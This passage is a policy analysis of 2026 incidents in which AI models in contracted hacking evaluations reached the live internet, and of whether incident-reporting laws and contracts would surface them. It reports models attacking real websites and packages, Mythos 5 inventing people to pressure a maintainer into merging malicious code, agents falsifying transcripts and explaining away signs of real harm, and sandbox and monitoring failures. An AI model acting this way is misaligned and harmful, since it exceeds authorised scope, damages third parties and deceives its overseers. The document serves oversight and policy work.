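The two companies that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. By September, Anthropic had notified everyone affected, including those in the January incident. OpenAI and Google also reported that the affected organisations had been contacted, but neither disclosed whether those organisations had noticed anything beforehand.

PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within about an hour, after 15 outside machines had installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. Several organisations therefore had good evidence of an attack, but they had no way to tell that it came from a model in a developer's test. Malicious packages are so common that this one was very unlikely to prompt anyone to contact an AI company.

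An outsider eventually made the connection. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, describes finding a message from someone called Boyd in an online group that looks for traces left by AI agents. In a document apparently written in early August, shortly after Anthropic's first disclosure, Boyd had identified a package named mlflow-ui as the one Anthropic's model uploaded. Hakan confirmed this. As with the unmatched signals in the Hugging Face case, somebody needed a specific detail to search for, and Anthropic's public description of the attack was enough to start from.

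Nobody outside Irregular can count the victims reliably, because each developer could see only its own model's visits. The company wrote that "different models" had targeted the website with the clashing name and that a few of Irregular's customers were involved, so the site OpenAI's model entered may be the one Opus 4.7 had entered. If so, adding up the developers' figures counts the same victim more than once, and the website's owner had to deal with several AI companies over what was, for the owner, a single security problem.

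### One scenario or several

Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how far the problem extended. Irregular wrote that the problem "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario.

The disagreement may be partly about what counts as the issue. Irregular concentrated on the clashing name, which seems to explain what OpenAI has described and much of what Google has. But the name had nothing to do with the PyPI upload or the research model's scan of 9,000 addresses. The open connection was common to all of Anthropic's incidents. Irregular acknowledged elsewhere in the same post that most of the problems it had found came from its controls on internet access.

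If one scenario was at fault, a client that never used it has no need to search its old records, but if the fault lay in how Irregular connected its machines, every client that ran any of its exercises has reason to check. Anthropic's more detailed account favours the second explanation.

Irregular also said that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's figures are compatible with that. The six runs it had found by July were about one in 23,500 of those it searched, though that total apparently included tests by others. Even a rate this low can produce incidents, because each assignment involves many runs.

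Suppose that one run in 10,000 attacks a real system and that four developers each order 5,000 runs. These numbers are invented but similar in scale to those Irregular describes. Each developer then has a 39% chance of at least one attack, so most would probably see none. The contractor, with all 20,000 runs, has an 86% chance of at least one and a 59% chance of two or more. It is far better placed than any client to discover a rare fault and see it recur. Irregular had this advantage for half a year, but it had no check that could detect attacks on real systems.

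### Was the set-up or the model to blame?

On 30 July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to" an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developer intends. The models had been told nothing was real and had mostly said they believed it. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that judgement and concluded that the models had also been misaligned. It admitted that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

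The evidence was most troubling for Mythos 5. Anthropic took each result the model had received during the incident and showed it, without any context, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said that what it saw was real only about 1% of the time. Researchers also restarted the model from earlier points in the transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real. This made it more likely to say the internet was real, but it carried on about as often. It abandoned its original plan only when a message stated outright that the machine it was dealing with was live on the public internet.

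The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was real but assumed, without checking, that it had permission to attack. The internal research model stopped by itself once it realised its target was real. Anthropic presented this in July as an encouraging sign, but the model kept attacking in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Anthropic acknowledged weaknesses in these experiments, including that an edited transcript is not the original situation and that other AI models did most of the grading. But a separate investigation at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) supports the same conclusion. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated an incident from the institute's own tests. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly,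 it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

Irregular, by contrast, wrote that the attacks on the website with the clashing name revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because the site was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken in. That is a reasonable point about ability, but it does not explain why a model that knew the site was real went ahead. Anthropic looked into this question by rerunning parts of the Opus 4.7 transcripts with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The model then went ahead significantly less often.

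Constantin's description of the affair as one supplier's problem therefore explains how the models got online, but doesn't fully explain what they did there. Anthropic still maintains that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. Even if that is true, the network fault and the models' behavior call for different warnings. Irregular's other clients need to know about the fault, and everyone who tests a model needs to know if it explains away evidence of real harm, whatever network they use.

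### The UK AI Security Institute's own test

On 25 July, the day after Anthropic identified its three incidents, the institute began a hacking test that included Mythos 5, with live internet access. Anthropic had stopped its own cybersecurity tests two days earlier. Anthropic says it notified Irregular and the affected companies on 27 July, but it has not disclosed whether it warned anyone else testing the model. At that stage it thought the cause was mainly Irregular's set-up, which may be why a wider warning did not seem urgent. Even so, a short message on 24 July could have given the institute a reason to reconsider its test.

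UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, for a total of 19 actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

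On the morning of 28 July the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. This is much faster than the half-year at Irregular, but the hour is counted from the alert, and the unsanctioned behaviour had started up to three days earlier. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. If the agent had not used Tor, the behaviour might have continued for longer.

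Detection was easier at the institute, which wrote the prompt, ran the network and monitored the machines itself, so its security team could contact the people running the test without first working out which company to call. The behaviour was also far more frequent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports it in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five. The institute counted failed attempts and minor breaches, so this rate cannot be compared directly with Irregular's one in 10,000, but behaviour this frequent is hard to miss for long.

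Keeping everything in one organisation did not prevent mistakes. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. The institute also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to advertise the models' power. That seems unlikely, because the account comes from a government body and describes its own lapses at length.

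The institute notified OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert and one day before both published. Its staff first had to review all 122 runs, and they found two actions by OpenAI's model, both in one run. In one of these, the model reused an access token for the code-sharing site GitHub that OpenAI says another developer's agent had left in public. Neither developer could have worked that out from its own model's transcripts, but the institute could have because it tested for both and had both sets.

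### Irregular beside Halliburton and Transocean

Among the contractors at Macondo, Transocean is the closer match to Irregular. It worked on many rigs and could learn from one what might go wrong on another, much as Irregular could see the same hazard in several places. Transocean's advisory about a near miss elsewhere apparently went unread on the Macondo rig. Irregular was better at passing the warning on, contacting affected developers directly and within days, but worse at noticing the hazard, because a client had to tell it first.

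Halliburton did not give BP all its cement test results, but there is no published evidence that Irregular knew about the open connection's consequences before 27 July and kept quiet. Afterwards, Irregular withheld information mainly from the public. Its position was more like that of Halliburton's mudlogger, who watched for trouble without access to Transocean's flow readings. Irregular's staff could watch the machines but may not have known what Anthropic had told the model about them.

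The comparison with Macondo fails on who was in charge, because the operator designed the well there, whereas Irregular, the contractor, designed the test environment. Its client supplied the dangerous component, a model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic seems to have recognised that this left responsibility unclear, and wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Irregular cannot easily use Halliburton's defence that it only did what the operator asked, because Irregular chose the company name and connected the machines.

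Sharing a contractor also means that one fault can affect several developers, and that the contractor can remove it for all of them. A bad cement job threatens one well, and a Transocean crew that stopped work did so on one rig. The fault at Irregular affected models from four developers, but Irregular could disable the scenario for every client at once. According to Semafor, it has since cut internet access for all the models it tests until it has a better way to contain them, although it maintains that some threats cannot be simulated realistically offline. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reported that the company plans better records of each exercise's set-up and faster sharing of information between the parties, but noted that it had given few details of what it had already fixed.

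## Whom the reporting laws bound when the 2026 incidents came

Irregular told its other clients about the break-ins within days of learning of them, but no AI law required it to tell anyone. California and the European Union had incident-reporting laws in force in July 2026, and New York and Illinois had passed theirs. All four laws place the main reporting duty on the developer, which must tell a public authority about defined kinds of events within a set time. Most of the deadlines start running only when the company that must report learns of the event.

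### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The company must report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the company discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It may amend its report later, so it can report before it has all the details.

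Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and loss of control of a model. Each counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

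Only the fourth kind can occur before anyone suffers harm, so the definition leaves out most near misses. It also leaves out much real damage, such as stolen passwords or deleted records at a company that survives the loss. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments added the words about death or bodily injury. Without those words, a model's escape from its developer's control might have qualified even if it hurt nobody.

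Members of the public may report incidents too. The Office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review anyone else's. Engineers at an evaluator or a cloud host could presumably use this channel, but they would face no deadline and no penalty for staying silent, and many would have signed confidentiality agreements. SB 53 stops developers from using contracts to silence employees who work on catastrophic risk, but a contractor's staff probably cannot rely on that protection.

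Even a prompt report might not help anyone connect two signals from the same incident. The state's form has to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally, but OpenAI and Hugging Face needed stolen credentials, a server name and a storage account to discover that they were investigating the same event. According to the codified text at Counsel Stack, the state may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. It will also publish anonymised, combined findings every year from 2027. The recipients do not include other companies, so a report from Anthropic about Irregular's network would not have reached Irregular's other clients by this route.

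### When a contractor knows first

SB 53 does not define "discovering" or specify whether a contractor's knowledge counts as the developer's. The Mixpanel breach shows how much this could matter. Mixpanel detected the breach on 9 November 2025 and gave OpenAI the affected data 16 days later, on 25 November. The breach happened before the law took effect, and leaked email addresses would not have met the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

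If the breach had been reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 25 November, OpenAI's 15 days to report would have ended on 10 December, 31 days after its contractor, Mixpanel, knew. If the 15 days had run from when Mixpanel knew, they would have ended on 24 November, the day before OpenAI had the data.

Neither result is satisfactory. Under the first rule, a month can pass without a report and without anyone breaking the law, and a developer that asks its contractors few questions will trigger few reporting deadlines. The second rule holds the developer responsible for a contractor's failure to report, which the developer may not have known about. A contract clause requiring contractors to notify the developer of incidents would solve much of the problem, but SB 53 does not require one.

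The date of discovery can be just as unclear within one company. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI discovered its problem in late May, when one team saw forbidden internet access; on 27 June, when on-call staff investigated; or only when its incident leaders understood what was happening.

### The EU's two duties

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The European Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, but Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the draft covers only Article 73.

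Under Article 73, the "provider", the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, reports to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* gives the deadlines as generally 15 days, 10 days if the incident may have caused a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

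The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must tell the provider about a serious incident "immediately". Under the draft guidance, this means within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* adds that if the deployer cannot reach the provider in that time, the provider's duties pass to the deployer. None of the three American state laws contains a similar notice duty or fallback.

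The wording of the deadline is less clear. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents* reproduces it as 15 days after "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer, becomes aware". This may mean that the provider's 15 days start when the deployer learns of the incident, or only that a deployer that has to report in the provider's place gets its own 15 days. On the first reading, a provider whose customer waited two weeks before calling would have one day left to report, so the 24-hour rule would protect the provider as well as the public.

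Article 73 fits the 2026 incidents badly, because a hacking test is not a high-risk product on the European market. Article 55 fits better, because it requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the Commission. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has not, so it must show by other means that it complies.

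METR (2026), in a comparison of the American and European rules, lists the Code's deadlines:

| Deadline | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Critical infrastructure has been badly disrupted |
| 5 days | A developer has suffered a major security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights |
| 10 days | Someone has died |
| 15 days | People's health or rights, their property or the environment have been seriously harmed |

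These periods also start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Hugging Face knew by 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July. The Code has stricter follow-up requirements. Developers send an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, including the root cause and the chain of events. An official would have a much better chance of matching two such reports than two short Californian statements.

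The Code also requires developers to tell business customers and users which channels they can use to report incidents. That should help people who have seen something worrying and do not know whom to tell, but it does not oblige them to report it. A bank that uses a high-risk system to assess loans must tell the provider about a serious incident within about a day. If the model behind that system also runs the bank's help desk and does something dangerous there, the bank may have no duty under the Act to tell anyone.

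The Code's provisions on external evaluators mostly concern what the evaluators receive. They should have adequate information about the model, which may include its system prompt, the standing instructions it works under. If Irregular's engineers did not know that Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, seeing the instructions would have given them a chance to object.

### New York and Illinois

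New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the reporting rules in Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither applied to the 2026 incidents. John Bailey compares both with SB 53 in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Rapid change is a good reason to keep safety standards general, but a weaker reason to define narrowly what developers must report, since a regulator that hears about few incidents will be slow to learn which rules are out of date.

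New York and Illinois set a shorter deadline than California and a stricter rule for when it starts. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report after it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* uses only the second test. A developer therefore gains little by postponing a formal conclusion. In the Mixpanel case, the 72 hours might have started when Mixpanel first told OpenAI it was investigating, before OpenAI had the data. But the developer still has to learn the facts, and neither law requires a contractor to send them.

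New York's original definition was much wider than California's. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request. The National Law Review lists other examples, including a critical failure of technical controls. The Hugging Face intrusion would arguably have qualified on both grounds. The legislature then replaced this definition with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the legislature also cut the maximum penalties, so that a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The new definition gave developers consistent rules across two large states but removed the part of New York's law that best fitted what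 happened a few months later.

Under one clause of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may still argue that another person or company was responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, read the governor's changes as letting a reporting company distinguish what it controlled from what third parties controlled. This is fair to a developer whose contractor left a connection open, and it may make developers less afraid to report. But the contractor has no duty to file its own account. Irregular and Anthropic still disagree about whether one test scenario was at fault or several, and under this law a regulator might hear only from Anthropic.

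Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed their own published safety frameworks. New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after heavy industry lobbying, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Illinois auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to make its employees and contractors follow the framework. An auditor could therefore ask who was responsible for checking a test contractor's network. But the auditor's report goes to the developer, which sends the state a redacted copy, and METR notes that the audit covers procedures, not whether the models are safe.

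Both states require a privately held developer to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. For a listed company the threshold is 50%, so the list will usually be empty or nearly empty. Regulators can use the list to find out which investors to question, but the investors have no duty to report anything.

### The duties side by side

"None" in this table means the law does not require a company in that role to report an AI incident. Other laws, such as data protection laws, may still require it to report a breach of its own systems.

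| Party | California | EU AI Act and Code | New York, from 2027 | Illinois, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tells the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery | Tells the AI Office; the Code allows 2 to 15 days from awareness | Tells the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of a determination or reasonable belief | Tells the state emergency agency and Attorney General within 72 hours of reasonable belief |
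| Deployer, including API customers | None; may report | Must tell the provider of a high-risk system at once; otherwise none | None; may report | None; may report |
| External evaluator | None; may report | None | None; may report | None; from 2028, annual auditors report to the developer |
| Cloud host | None; may report | None | None; may report | None; may report |
| Data vendor | None; may report | None | None; may report | None; may report |
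| Investor | None; may report | None | None; the developer lists large owners | None; the developer lists large owners |

A company with two roles has the duties of both. In California, for example, Google must report critical incidents involving its own models, but not those it notices while hosting Anthropic's models. Lawmakers who want evaluators or hosts to report will have to name them in the law, as with the offshore rules.

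### Why SB 53 missed the OpenAI intrusion

California officials said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's duty to report incidents applies to all of a developer's frontier models, including those still in testing, and the state's form covers internal use. The law's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it, but this matters mostly for the report a developer must publish when it releases a model.

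The more likely obstacle is the level of harm. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The part of the definition on deception comes closest, because OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts, but it would be hard to show that the small falsifications METR and Redwood found materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Mythos 5 invented several people during the UK AI Security Institute's test, but that would not count as deceiving its developer, Anthropic, because the target was a software maintainer.

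The companies therefore told each other and the public more about the 2026 incidents than SB 53 required. OpenAI told JFrog about the software flaw and later announced the intrusion. Hugging Face notified law enforcement and its users. Anthropic told Irregular and the victims, and Irregular told the other developers. Most of these notices reached someone who could act on them immediately, which a filing with the state of California might not have done.

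To show whether a wider definition would have changed anything, the next table applies the three main deadlines to two possible dates of discovery. These are 11 July, when data first leaked from Hugging Face, and 21 July, when OpenAI announced its models' role.

| When OpenAI's clock starts | 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | 5 days (EU Code, cybersecurity) | 15 days (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
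| 27 June, when on-call staff identified the message board | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 20 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

Counted from 20 July, every reporting deadline fell after OpenAI had gone public. Counted from 27 June, a 72-hour deadline would have brought a report to a regulator 11 days before the first leak, while California's 15-day deadline would have fallen a day after it. The earlier report would have required a law that covered forbidden internet access even if it had not yet harmed anyone, and an official who took the access more seriously than OpenAI's own staff did.

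Google's case better shows what a wider law could add. If Irregular told Google about the incidents by 31 July, as Irregular's account implies, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 15 August, about five weeks before Google confirmed them. California officials would have known, but the public might not have, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests.

### The European exemption for research

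The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". In October 2026 The Next Web reported that some lawyers thought this meant the law did not cover the companies' tests. METR quotes the same exclusion but says the Act's safety duties bind developers whose models are, or will be, deployed in the EU.

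The wording gives the lawyers a reasonable argument that the exclusion covers the unreleased model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face, but a much weaker one for a model already on sale. Irregular usually tested an older model alongside the one awaiting release, so the exclusion might cover some runs in an assignment but not others, even though they used the same faulty network. Researchers need freedom to make models fail on purpose, and most such failures affect nobody outside the laboratory. That reason for an exemption no longer applies once a test reaches a real company's systems.

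Timing also complicates enforcement, because the duties on providers of these models have applied since August 2025 but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, after the break-ins. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The investigations could settle how far the exemption extends. Irregular would probably be mainly a source of evidence in them, since it had no reporting duty of its own under Article 55.

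### Proposals to change the law

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presents the request as a response to the Hugging Face intrusion. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

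This would be a substantial improvement, because it does not require a death and the word "could" might cover some near misses. But the agents' port sweep on 27 June took place inside OpenAI's own network, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not threaten a third party. As Constantin describes it, the proposal also applies only to developers, so a contractor that noticed a break-in first would still have no duty to tell anyone.

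Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the law firm Goodwin, that bill would have required safety testing, audits and a means of shutting models down. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a leading model. This would have given cloud hosts a legal role, but mainly in identifying customers rather than reporting what those customers' models did.

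In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also told agencies to speed up work under two new laws, one on independent organisations that assess AI systems and one on a state register of AI auditors. The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include wider incident reporting, state power to order an emergency shutdown, and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

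Independent testers with access throughout development would see far more than most outsiders do now. The governor's announcement does not specify whether they would have to tell the state about an incident or only the developer. If they had to tell only the developer, they would be in much the same position as Irregular, holding signals from several clients with no legal duty to warn anyone else.

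A wider law would also give officials more reports to read, and without good sorting the important ones could go unread. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead author, recommends that California ensure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and describes how to sort that information as a design choice the state has to make early.

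In Washington, Congress had three main proposals before it in early December, none of them law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes them as creating a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Their main demands fall on developers:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* analysed, would have overridden state rules on incident reporting, including SB 53, but with an exception for rules on deployers. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place.
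- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Approval at release would come too late for incidents like those of 2026, many of which happened during testing.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

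The SAFE AI Act would do the most to bring in signals from outside the developer, though its main duties also fall on developers. Evaluators working inside a company could read alerts without waiting for someone to send them. Liability would give a company in Hugging Face's position a financial reason to find out whose model had attacked it, but it could also make a developer's lawyers more cautious about sharing information with that company, as litigation did after Macondo.

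## Proposals for making partners and contractors share incident knowledge

A wider reporting duty for developers would still not cover incidents that only a contractor, customer or victim has seen. Contracts could require these parties to tell the developer, or the law could require them to tell an authority. Companies could send reports to a shared body, or outside investigators could collect evidence from everyone involved. Other industries have tried all four approaches, with mixed results.

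### Contracts that bring incidents to the developer

An upstream-notice clause requires every company that tests, hosts or builds on a model to tell the developer about an incident within a set time. This helps because the developer can usually stop the activity and search its own records.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic began revising their terms for outside testers in August 2026. On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review that would cover when a test must stop, how partners handle passwords and keys, and how they notify OpenAI of an incident and escalate it. On 31 August, Anthropic published the practices it had asked every organisation to accept before testing unreleased models with reduced security safeguards:

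- Test machines have no internet connection by default, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the first run, the model itself tries to escape from the test environment, under close human supervision and with the internet off.
- The partner confirms that the task has a solution, since models often look for another way to finish a task they cannot complete.
- Prompts contain instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may be false ("You do not have internet access").
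- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes beyond the agreed scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, had criticised testers for concentrating on the model and neglecting the systems around it. Anthropic's list applies much the same criticism to the test environment. The list covers preventing and noticing incidents, but it does not require partners to report them to Anthropic, set a deadline for reporting or specify what evidence to keep. The private contracts may contain all three requirements. If they do not require reporting, a partner could follow every published practice and stop a bad run without telling Anthropic.

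A clause in European data-protection law could serve as a model. Under Article 33(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, a company that handles personal data on behalf of another (a "processor") must notify that other company (the "controller") "without undue delay" after learning of a breach. The controller must then notify the regulator, within 72 hours where feasible.

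European regulators had to decide when those 72 hours begin, a question California's SB 53 leaves open. In their 2017 draft guidance, they counted from when the processor knew of the breach. In the final 2018 guidance, they changed this to when the processor tells the controller. This is fairer to the controller, but a slow processor can delay all the later notifications. The processor therefore risks its own fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

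The rule has not prevented long delays. Blackbaud, an American company that stores donor records for charities and universities, including many in Britain, discovered a ransomware attack in May 2020 and told its customers two months later. It first told them that the attacker had not reached bank details or social security numbers. According to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, Blackbaud's technical staff learned within days that this was wrong but did not tell the executives responsible for public statements. A notice clause cannot ensure that a supplier's staff share information with one another, so it should also require the supplier to correct its first notice if that proves wrong.

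Ticketmaster's British company had the opposite problem in 2018, when outsiders warned it of a problem and it was slow to act. Attackers had tampered with a supplier's chat tool on the company's payment page, and several banks warned Ticketmaster about fraud on cards its customers had used. The British regulator found that Ticketmaster took nine weeks after the first warning to start checking the traffic through that page.

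The main weakness of relying on contracts is that only the developer receives the partner's warnings. If it misreads one or prefers to keep quiet, nobody else has a copy. A contract could reduce this risk by stating that the partner may also warn an authority or anyone in immediate danger. It should also require a developer that finds a problem to warn everyone testing its models at the time. Such a clause would have covered the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026.

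After a partner tells the developer about an incident, the developer decides what to tell everyone else. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a voluntary reporting process, together with six reports of concerning behaviour. Any employee may flag a case. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer. This is reasonable because a victim may need time to repair its systems, but these are also the cases in which other companies are most likely to hold matching evidence. OpenAI could tell the affected companies at once and publish technical details later.

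### Suppliers that report to an authority

A law could instead require the supplier to report to a public authority, whether or not its client does. The United States adopted a version of this rule for cars after a series of tyre failures in the 1990s.

The treads of some Firestone tyres were coming apart at speed, often on Ford Explorers, which then tended to roll over. Firestone had the warranty and injury claims for the tyres. Ford had complaints about the vehicle and reports from dealers abroad, but it did not routinely see Firestone's claims, because tyres came with the tyre maker's own warranty. In 1999 Ford began replacing the tyres in Saudi Arabia. According to a Ford memo from March that year, Firestone's lawyers had reservations about notifying Saudi owners, partly because they thought they would then have to notify the American government.

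The insurer State Farm noticed the pattern first. In July 1998 Sam Boyden, an analyst there, emailed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, about 21 failures of these tyres in the company's claims. State Farm had no duty to report them, and NHTSA either did not read the email or misread it. The agency did not open an investigation until May 2000. Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres that August, and NHTSA eventually linked the failures to more than 270 deaths.

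Congress passed the TREAD Act within three months of the recall. It requires manufacturers to tell NHTSA about safety campaigns abroad within five working days. Under the rules that followed, makers of vehicles and tyres must also regularly send it figures on deaths, injuries, property damage and warranty claims. NHTSA can therefore compare Ford's figures with Firestone's without either company having to ask the other. Makers of most other parts report only claims involving deaths.

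An older American rule for vehicle defects fits AI contractors even better. If a defective part is in vehicles from more than one manufacturer, the part's maker must report the defect, and each manufacturer must report on its own vehicles. Irregular was in a similar position to the part maker, because faults in its test environment affected models from four developers. Under an equivalent rule, Irregular would have filed one report on the environment, and each developer would have filed one on its own models.

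The TREAD Act has produced far more data, but neither companies nor officials have made full use of it. Honda left 1,729 claims of death or injury out of its reports over about eleven years and paid $70 million in penalties in 2015. NHTSA considered investigating airbag failures in General Motors cars in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times. A faulty ignition switch caused the failures, and the company's compensation fund later linked the switch to 124 deaths. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2015 that NHTSA did not check whether manufacturers' early-warning data were complete and accurate.

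The limited duty on parts makers also left a gap. Takata, which supplied airbags to many carmakers, pleaded guilty in 2017 to deceiving them with false test reports. A duty to report claims involving deaths would not have exposed those tests before a death led to a claim. Such a duty would not have covered Halliburton's unstable cement or Irregular's open network connection either. AI contractors would have to be required to report dangerous findings even if no one has been hurt.

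Heim and colleagues favour a version of this duty for cloud hosts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out the case against a broad duty of any kind. The Forum, an industry body that six large AI companies belong to, warns that broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials might overlook the serious ones, and that making companies report does not give anyone the capacity to respond. Its members have an interest in the argument because they would have to file many of these reports, but State Farm's email and the General Motors case both support it.

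A narrow reporting trigger would address much of this objection. The rule could require a contractor to report only when a client's model reaches a real system outside the test, or when one fault affects two or more clients. Under that rule, Irregular would probably have filed a handful of reports in 2026. The authority would still need staff who could understand the reports.

### A shared body that pools reports

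Companies could also report to a dedicated body run by them or by a public institution. The offshore industry's SafeOCS works this way for near misses. In AI, the closest existing arrangement belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three types of information: exploitable flaws in models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including a model's ability to act on its own. According to the Forum, recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as designing tests or preparing for incidents. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security flaws, safety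 protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. It gives no figures or individual cases, so outsiders cannot judge how often a warning from one member changed what another did.

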